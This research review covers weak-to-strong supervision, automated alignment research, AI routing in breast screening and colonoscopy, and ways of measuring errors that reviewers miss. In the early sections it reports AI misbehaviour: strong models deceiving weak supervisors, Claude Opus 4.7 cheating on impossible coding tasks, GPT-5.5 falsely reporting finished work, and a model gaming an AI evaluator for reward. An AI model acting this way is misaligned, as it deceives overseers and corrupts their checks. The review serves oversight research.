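They suggest that strong models may detect what their supervisors don't know and become more prone to deceive them. There may be a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on the strong model having any information about its supervisor. Suppose the weak model's labels give the right answer 90% confidence on a familiar case and 60% on an unfamiliar one, and the strong model learns both figures. If the competing aim lowers its confidence in the right answer by 15 points, the strong model still gets the familiar case right, with 75%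 confidence, but gets the unfamiliar one wrong, because its confidence in the right answer falls to 45%.

The results of the attempted remedies fit this explanation. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not lower the scores. Discarding bad labels on unfamiliar cases doesn't supply good ones, so the training still had little to counteract the competing aim. Having the weak model train an intermediate model, which then trained the strong one, only partly lowered the scores.

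In a follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) found that the problem varies greatly. They calculated the share of a strong model's errors that it made confidently while its supervisor was unsure. They used two datasets of human preferences and trained each model either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning.

| How the weak model learned | How the strong model learned | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | HH-RLHF dataset |
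|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share was higher in all four comparisons when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning. It was also closely related to how widely the strong model's confidence varied, and Osooli and colleagues propose using that variation as an early warning sign. Part of the relationship is inevitable, because a model whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. The results cover eight combinations, all using Llama models, so they don't show which figure is typical.

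Choosing a more accurate supervisor may not be enough either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues for choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them, and reports that it matters how well the supervisor and student complement each other. It also proves that a supervisor's value to the student can't be determined from how often the two agree. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the student will rarely correct it, even though they often agree.

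### When AI systems do the safety research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One widely discussed plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

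1. The research has to produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe.
2. That estimate depends on judgements that people are systematically bad at, such as whether an honesty test on today's system is relevant to a more capable one.
3. If developers train agents on people's assessments of such work, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, whether or not it is right.
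4. The errors that remain will therefore be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
5. A mistaken estimate could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, the probability that all ten mislead would be one in ten billion. If they instead all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is 10%. Papers written by copies of the same model may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

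Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people don't make and that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test of a model's honesty in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model. This qualifies the case for complementarity, because most people can still miss an error that no person would make.

The argument's weak point is the lack of measurements. Reviewers miss hard-to-notice errors in human research too, so the training in step 3 is what sets AI research apart. As evidence of current problems, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught those errors, so the tests show that trained models produce misleading work but don't show that AI research contains more undetected errors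 than human research.

In one of the best replies, a commenter on the paper's LessWrong summary expects people to discount research they know AI systems wrote. Millions of AI papers might then persuade people only as much as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. Discounting would help, but the right discount depends on an error rate that reviewers can't observe. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, but the research they did still made them more confident in its wrong answers on average.

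Another commenter, who works on checking physical AI systems such as robots, thinks more of the work can be supervised than the paper implies. Reviewers could list the situations that matter and check whether tests have covered each one, which is easier than making a single judgement about safety. The commenter accepts that this wouldn't solve the problem of shared assumptions or show that a test is relevant.

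Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental work. He thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that scientists usually correct their mistakes, but point out that they do so through repeated attempts. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and could safely take that long to discover they were wrong.

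### Learning from cases that people can check

If people can't label hard cases reliably, developers can train a model on easier ones and hope that what it learns carries over. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that this often works well. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade level, and found that language models trained on easy questions sometimes did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They also point out that labels for hard questions tend to be noisier and more expensive. Developers can therefore do better by collecting easy labels, even if they mainly care about the hard questions.

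A later paper, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), is less encouraging. It found that training on only easy or only hard questions did not carry over consistently to other levels of difficulty. The results may differ partly because this paper measured difficulty by how models performed, while six of Hase and colleagues' seven measures reflected difficulty for people. Some questions are hard for people but fairly easy for a model, and training on easy questions could be enough to bring out what the model already knows about them. When a question is hard for both, the model may have little relevant knowledge for training to bring out.

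Whether training carries over also depends on the form of the problem. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every method of training on small problems improved performance on larger ones of the same kind. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training programme helped. So success on longer versions of a familiar task is weak evidence of success on a task that looks different.

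All these experiments could measure success because the researchers had correct answers to the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody has those answers for some alignment tasks, so nobody can check whether the training carried over. They suggest experimenting with tasks that only specialists can judge. Specialists who can each check a narrow part of a problem might also supply some of the missing labels.

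When a computer or a later event can settle the answer, developers don't need to rely on reviewers' approval. They can train on all errors, not just the ones reviewers notice, and even a small number of true answers may help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an AI evaluator answered questions about a model's work, and those answers determined the model's reward. The model's accuracy improved at first but collapsed when training continued for much longer. The reward kept rising because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "yes". Including true answers for either 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

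This is the most practical result here, though it comes from reasoning tasks with known answers. The true answers presumably helped because they came from the same kind of problem as the others. If developers could get true answers only for easy cases, a model might learn to be accurate on those but only persuasive on harder ones.

A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one round of training, *ContextRL* (2026) found that about 20,600 of 230,000 responses, or 8.9%, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Training on final answers alone would have rewarded all of them. Faulty reasoning matters little if people need only the answer, but a safety argument with a true conclusion and a bad proof may fail when someone applies it to the next system.

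Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when waiting for the outcome is itself dangerous. Developers can run a model's code in isolation to see whether it works, but it would be unsafe to give a powerful system control of a power grid to see whether it would misuse it.

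## Medical screening, where later outcomes reveal the misses

Breast cancer screening lets researchers find mistakes that every reviewer missed, because a cancer that nobody noticed on a mammogram often grows until the woman or her doctor finds it. Programmes in Sweden and Germany have used AI to help decide how much attention radiologists give each mammogram. Researchers could use these later cancers to check whether misses are concentrated among the mammograms that got the least attention.

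### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. These cancers are typically more aggressive than others, and their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening programme works. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening found only about 70% to 72% of breast cancers even though two radiologists read each mammogram.

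Interval cancers don't depend on the original readers' opinions, but they are only partial ground truth for readers' mistakes, because some of the tumours weren't visible at the time of the screen. Byng's *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* describes 2,396 interval cancers in Germany. Reviewers judged that 374 of them (16%) were false negatives, which a reader should have noticed, and that another 468 (20%) had shown minimal signs.

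Sorting interval cancers this way reintroduces human judgement. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the categories were agreed in an "informed" review by radiologists who knew that a cancer had appeared. A faint mark is easier to see when you know it became a tumour, so such reviews may overstate what the first readers could have noticed.

Other misses never become interval cancers. A slow-growing tumour may stay hidden until the next screen, when its detection looks like a success for screening. Researchers can include these tumours by following women past the next screen, but they will also count some tumours that began to grow after the first screen.

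### CoDoC and the first tests on old mammograms

Researchers first tested routing on old images whose outcomes they already knew. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a staged deferral system that uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score for each image. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and Nature Medicine published a version of the study in 2023.

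CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, with separate estimates for people with and without the disease. The developers choose how much a missed cancer matters compared with a false alarm, and CoDoC defers to clinicians at the scores where, by that weighting, they do better than the AI. Because cancers are rare, a few chance results could greatly change the scores at which it defers. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which helped on a small American dataset and made almost no difference on a large British one.

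The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The women were screened every three years, so that period included some cancers found at the next screening. CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual two readers and arbitration, with 25% fewer false positives and a 66% lower workload for clinicians.

At a similar setting, CoDoC would have missed about 131 of the 414 cancers, compared with about 134 for the original readers. These totals don't show how many of the 131 were on mammograms that the AI decided alone. The underlying records could, because they hold the AI's score and the original readers' decisions for each woman. They could also show how many cancers the AI missed but a reader caught.

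Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of them but gave no improvement with the two most accurate. To test whether any confidence-based rule could have helped those two, the researchers fitted a very flexible one to the test answers themselves, but it gained almost nothing. They suggest this kind of analysis can identify where radiologists checking an AI's work would be least likely to spot its errors. The analysis is a useful first guide, but the radiologists had read the X-rays independently, so it doesn't measure how they would respond to the AI's answer.

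Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical. Later studies have tested AI in working screening programmes, with a radiologist still looking at every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The Swedish trial MASAI reveals more about where misses gather because, unlike these two studies, it used AI to give some mammograms fewer readers than others.

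### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading, and later excluded 19 of them. The AI gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

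The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. The table uses figures from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
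| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out a meaningful increase in interval cancers. It did not show that AI support reduces these cancers, because the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

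The improvement in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.03), but it doesn't mean that misses fell by as much. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If detection had risen from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%, about two thirds of the observed improvement. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have been found before the next screen.

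The total number of interval cancers doesn't show how many were in women whose mammograms had only one reader, but a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, allows a rough guess. The AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the split was similar in Sweden, about 45 of the 82 interval cancers (55%) were in women whose mammograms had one reader.

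On these assumptions, more than half the interval cancers would be among women whose mammograms had one reader, but that group is also much larger. A 44% reduction in readings implies that roughly 12% of mammograms had two readers. There would therefore be about one interval cancer for every 1,000 women whose mammograms had one reader, and almost six for every 1,000 whose mammograms had two.

To find out whether a second reader would have noticed those cancers, researchers need to know the outcomes for low-scoring mammograms that had two readers. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that her team was running the same AI on the control group's mammograms for this comparison. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible at screening. Together, the analyses should show whether removing a reader caused screening to miss more visible cancers.

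### PRAIM: the "normal" label and the safety net

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German arrangement called PRAIM that kept two readers for every mammogram. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use software with two AI features:

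- **The "normal" label.** The software labels mammograms that the AI finds highly unsuspicious, and radiologists can see the label before they start reading.
- **The safety net.** If a radiologist judges a mammogram to be normal but the AI finds it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area. The radiologist can then change the decision or keep it.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Radiologists with AI support did not call more women back for further tests.

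The safety net sensibly shows the AI's opinion only after the radiologist has formed one. Its alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their decision 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. It catches human mistakes but can't correct the AI's own misses, because no alert appears if the AI labels a cancer "normal" and the radiologist agrees.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the AI had labeled "normal", compared with 30 seconds on those it had not classified. They might have read the "normal" mammograms faster even without the label, but Eisemann and colleagues couldn't check this because they couldn't measure reading times in the control group. However, the AI also scored the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the results, which allows a more useful comparison. The next table covers only mammograms that the AI considered normal.

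| Per 100,000 mammograms the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed by a panel of radiologists | 5,186 | 5,089 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,230 | 1,084 |
| Biopsies | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 13 | 23 |

The last row represents 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. You would expect this shortfall of about 16 if the label made radiologists less likely to notice the AI's mistakes.

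The other rows make that explanation less convincing. Radiologists in the AI group discussed these mammograms as often as the control group did and called slightly more women back, so they were not approving everything with a "normal" label. There were also few cancers, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which radiologists chose the AI software. The standard software had better tools for examining suspicious areas, so a radiologist who noticed something odd on a labelled mammogram may have switched to it. If neither reader then used the AI software for the report, the case would have counted in the control group.

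Even if the label caused all 16 misses, the safety net led to far more diagnoses. The comparison isn't exact, because 61 of the 204 cancers were an early form that might never have become dangerous, and the other reader might have noticed some of the rest. Eisemann and colleagues see an advantage in automation bias here, since a "normal" label may discourage radiologists from calling healthy women back.

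They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled "normal". The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in them, but its detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer mammograms.

The calculation can't include cancers that nobody found, and without them the 20 cancers don't show what share of the AI's misses radiologists caught. That share would be half if another 20 visible cancers came to light later, and a tenth if another 180 did. The 2025 paper had no data on interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to study after two to three years of follow-up.

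### Low-risk cases and human-hard cases

Giving less attention to low-risk mammograms is different from giving an AI system the cases people find hard. Low-risk mammograms are unlikely to show cancer, so most are easy, and a radiologist who calls one normal is nearly always right. In PRAIM, radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms that the AI classified as normal across the two groups.

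The few cancers in mammograms the AI rates low-risk may still be very hard to find, since whatever made the AI miss them may make a radiologist miss them too. If one in 2,000 of these mammograms shows cancer, a radiologist who calls them all normal is 99.95% accurate but catches none of the AI's misses.

Mammograms of very dense breasts come closer to being human-hard, because dense tissue can hide a tumour. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in MASAI, AI support raised sensitivity from 60% to 71.1% for women with extremely dense breasts, a larger gain than for women overall. This isn't a worrying sign, partly because of how MASAI used the AI. When the AI rated such a mammogram highly suspicious, it added a second reader and marked the area to examine, whereas a router that gives human-hard cases to the AI takes readers away from them.

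MASAI and PRAIM are therefore good evidence for using AI to save work on mammograms that are probably normal, but much weaker evidence for letting AI alone decide the cases that people find hard. CoDoC comes closer to letting AI decide those cases, but it too sent radiologists more of the cases where people did better. It deferred to them more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less accurate than the radiologists, although it was not given the women's ages.

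### Unaided skill after exposure to AI

Any results from these programmes also depend on people keeping the skills they had when the studies began. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who had started using AI became worse at finding bowel growths without it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

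In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marked possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

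Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. If merely expecting help reduces attention, reviewers could also become less attentive when they know that an AI system has already examined a case.

Other changes could explain the fall, because this was an observational comparison of two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or seen different kinds of patient. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, a pattern that chance variation tends to produce. The average number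 of advanced adenomas, the more serious kind, hardly changed.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that did use AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. AI tools generally raise detection in trials, so something may have lowered it in all colonoscopies, with or without AI. That could have been a loss of skill, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would have the same effect.

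A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

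| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better while using AI, but their skill afterwards was no better or worse than before. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible effects excludes a lasting fall in skill as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies used different measures.

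Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect fades once people go back to working without AI. That would offer only limited reassurance about oversight, because reviewers of AI decisions would normally keep working with AI.

### How skill loss could lower catch rates

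The catch rate depends partly on how likely a reviewer was to be right alone. In the earlier invented example of cases whose answers are hard to inspect, reviewers caught 87% of errors on cases they could decide easily and 28% on cases they found hard. If their chance of being right alone fell by a fifth on both, which is close to the relative fall in Poland, the number of errors they miss out of every 100 would more than double on the easy cases, from 13 to 28, but rise only from 72 to 76 on the hard ones.

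The difference arises because reviewers catch errors on easy cases mainly by trusting their own judgement. On hard cases they were often wrong or deferred to the AI even before they lost any skill. Skill loss would therefore weaken the main protection in Wilder and colleagues' result. That protection lasts only if pathologists keep reading enough of the easy slides themselves.

People's skill at hard cases may fade in a different way. If a router gives those cases to an AI system, people stop practising on them, and new staff may never learn to decide them. The first reviewers would have learned the work before the AI took it over, but later reviewers would have to check decisions they had rarely made themselves.

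An organisation's own error records could seem to improve as catch rates fell. In breast screening, the decline would eventually show up in interval cancers, but only after up to two years and only if the effect was large. Even in the MASAI trial, with about 53,000 women in each group, a difference of 11 interval cancers could have been due to chance.

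## Designing evaluations and routing for the cases reviewers judge badly

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about some of the cancers that every reader missed. Most organisations that use AI get no such feedback, so they have to search deliberately for the errors that reviewers miss. The figures they already have, such as the AI's average accuracy and the number of errors reviewers report, can improve while the number of missed errors grows.

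In the earlier 1,000-case example, reviewers catch 90% of the AI's errors on the 800 easy cases and 30% on the 200 hard ones. Suppose an update makes model A much better at easy cases and worse at hard ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors on easy cases | 40 | 8 |
| AI errors on hard cases | 10 | 30 |
| Average accuracy | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Errors reviewers report | 39 | 16 |
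| Surviving errors | 11 | 22 |

Accuracy rises and reviewers report less than half as many errors, but twice as many errors get past them.

### What to report

An evaluation would expose this if it gave the following figures separately for easy and hard cases:

- the AI's error rate
- the share of its errors that reviewers catch
- the share of its right answers that reviewers reject
- the accuracy of unaided people on the items the AI got wrong

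Evaluators can calculate the last figure without a review experiment, using any test that both people and the AI have taken. Overall human accuracy is a poor substitute. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers corrected far fewer of its errors, but overall human accuracy barely changed.

Evaluators need unaided answers from one group of people to decide which cases are hard, and they should then measure accuracy on those cases with a different group. Suppose three people guess on every yes-or-no question in a test. All three will be wrong on about one question in eight, so those questions will look very hard, but new guessers would get about half of them right.

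### Random audits

In an audit, someone with access to strong ground truth, such as an expert panel, checks a sample of decisions. It is tempting to audit only the suspicious ones, but the errors found that way don't show how common errors are among the rest. If auditors pick cases at random and know each case's chance of selection, they can estimate the total:

estimated surviving errors = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over all the errors the audit finds

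Suppose reviewers have approved 8,000 easy decisions and 2,000 hard ones. Auditors check each easy decision with 1% probability and each hard one with 10% probability, or about 80 easy and 200 hard decisions. They find one error among the easy decisions and six among the hard ones. They weight each error by the inverse of its audit probability, so the easy error counts as 100 and each hard error counts as 10. The estimate is therefore 160 surviving errors, or 1.6% of all decisions. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2.5%, from seven errors in 280 audits.

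Extra audits of hard cases make the estimate for those cases more precise but the estimated total noisier. If the auditors had happened to find no errors among the easy decisions, the estimated total would have been 60 instead of 160. Weighting also cannot account for errors in decisions that have no chance of being selected for audit.

Auditors can still reserve some audits for suspicious cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about work they did with AI, to check that the researchers understand it. Auditors would choose some of the work at random and some because of warning signs. If 5% of the work would fail an audit, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 90 audits have a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the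 prospect of an audit to make people more careful. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The same arithmetic shows what auditors can conclude when they find no errors. If 2% of approved hard decisions were wrong, a random audit of 150 of them would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors. So if the audit finds none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases audited gives a quick approximation of this bound.

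Now suppose the auditors draw their 150 cases evenly from all decisions, and one fifth of those decisions are human-hard. The sample will contain only about 30 hard cases, and finding no errors in them gives an upper bound of about 10% on their error rate. The auditors can still say that no more than about 2% of all decisions are likely to be wrong. But if all those errors were on hard cases, about 10% of the hard cases would be wrong.

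These bounds assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they are ordinary reviewers who catch only 30% of errors on hard cases, finding no errors in 150 cases is consistent with a true error rate of almost 7%.

Catch rates are harder to measure than error rates because only the AI's errors provide information about them. Auditors have to sample the AI's decisions before review, so that the sample includes those reviewers later reject. If the AI errs on 5% of hard cases, an audit of 150 will contain about seven or eight errors. If there are eight and reviewers caught four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 16% to 84%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either side would take an audit of more than 1,500 hard cases, each requiring an expert.

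### Correcting an AI judge with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference makes expert labels go further by combining them with cheap predictions. An AI judge scores every case, experts check a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's average over all cases + (experts' average − judge's average) over the sample

Suppose an AI judge flags 4% of 2,000 hard decisions as wrong. Experts check 200 of them at random and find 14 errors, while the judge flagged eight of the 200. The judge's rate is about 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 7%.

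Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic version of the method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians introduced in the 1970s. Mozer also discusses what goes wrong when a judge's errors differ between groups. A judge that is too lenient on hard cases and too strict on easy ones can be right on average, so evaluators who want the error rate on hard cases need a separate correction for those cases.

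The correction removes the judge's bias however bad the judge is, but a bad judge saves little expert time. If evaluators give the judge's scores the best possible weight, and have scores for far more cases than experts could check, 200 expert labels are worth about 200 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge and the experts. That is about 333 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 222 when it is 0.1. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and advises against calculating anything from fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that the correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people, because with many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding from raw scores was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

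A simpler method gives most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted AI answers into ten groups by automatic score, collected human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the labels. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Taking more labels from the groups where the automatic scores seemed uncertain sometimes helped a lot, but it could also make the estimate worse, because human judgements varied widely on some answers where the automatic scores indicated high confidence.

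Liu and colleagues were trying to recover what people would have said about every answer, so human judgement was correct by definition. But human judgement is unreliable on human-hard cases, so if ordinary reviewers supply the labels, prediction-powered inference will correct the judge towards the reviewers' mistakes.

### Planted errors

Because real errors are scarce, evaluators often plant their own and count how many of them reviewers find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces the method to Mills in 1972. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a program, and a colleague finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the colleague has found 75% of both, so there were 40 real errors and 10 remain. But if real errors are harder to find and the colleague has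 found only half of them, there were 60 and 30 remain.

Aurigemma and Panko report that in practice, planting errors has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones. They suggest this is because people tend to plant simple errors. Results on planted errors can also be misleading for one kind of checker and not for another. In an earlier study, two software tools flagged at least 80% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. When Aurigemma and Panko tested two other tools on mistakes that students had made naturally, the tools were almost useless, while people did about as well as they had with planted errors in previous studies.

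Planted errors aren't always easier to spot than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that an AI critic missed each one at least some of the time. People found these bugs harder to spot than a set of ChatGPT's own bugs. But that set included only bugs that a person had already noticed, so the comparison leaves out the unnoticed bugs, which are the ones that matter for studying errors that survive review.

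It helps to plant errors at several levels of subtlety, since a single overall catch rate mostly reflects how hard the evaluator made the test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers to test AI systems that review research. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. On average, nearly every system caught more errors as the errors became more obvious. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

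They also had each system review a clean copy of every paper, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every planted error. In *FinVerBench* (2026), which tested language models on financial statements, nine of 14 complete runs with the original instructions were severely biased towards reporting errors. But clean copies can contain genuine mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts a report of a defect that nobody planted as a false alarm even when the report is correct, which penalises the most thorough reviewers.

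The source of the planted errors matters too. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that bugs made by language models were tightly clustered, while human bugs were much more varied. Tests built mainly from AI-generated material missed many of the human bugs. Errors that people invent could likewise leave out the few kinds an AI system makes most often. The best errors to plant are probably ones that random audits have found in the system's approved work, because reviewers have already missed them once. Evaluators can put them into similar cases and see whether other reviewers catch them.

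### Sandwiching non-experts between the AI and experts

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise an AI on work they couldn't judge alone, with experts supplying the correct answers. Recchia and colleagues credit Cotra with the idea, which Irving and Askell had partly anticipated. The design Bowman and colleagues used, described in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), relies on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. Non-experts supervise the AI using an oversight method, and the researchers compare the result with what experts achieve. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method's effect by the remaining gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

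The gap between non-experts and experts can shrink without anyone catching an error. Suppose unaided non-experts are right on 50% of questions, the AI on 75% and experts on 95%. Non-experts who accept every AI answer will score 75%, which closes more than half of the gap, but they will also approve all of the AI's mistakes. A sandwiching study is therefore much more informative if it reports how many of the AI's wrong answers the non-experts rejected, and how many of its right answers they rejected.

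The participants also need to be real non-experts, since the earlier successes that Recchia and colleagues re-examined probably came partly from participants knowing things the AI didn't. In alignment research, even experts may be unreliable, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. The result then serves as the correct answer, although a project with a clear result may be easier to judge than one without.

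### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some cases are hard because they cross several specialities. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this.

The method applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says yes, the evaluator knows the correct answer; otherwise, the evaluator rules out that one answer and checks whether the AI chose it.

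If the AI is right, it can't have chosen the answer that the specialist ruled out. If the AI is wrong, it chose one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and because the evaluator picked the specialist at random, there is a 1 in K − 1 chance that it is the one ruled out. So the AI's error rate is K − 1 times the share of "no" questions on which it chose the ruled-out answer. If q is the share on which it avoided that answer, then

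estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four possible answers, and specialists have ruled one out on each of 300 questions. If the AI chose the ruled-out answer on 15 of them, it avoided that answer 95% of the time, so q is 0.95 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

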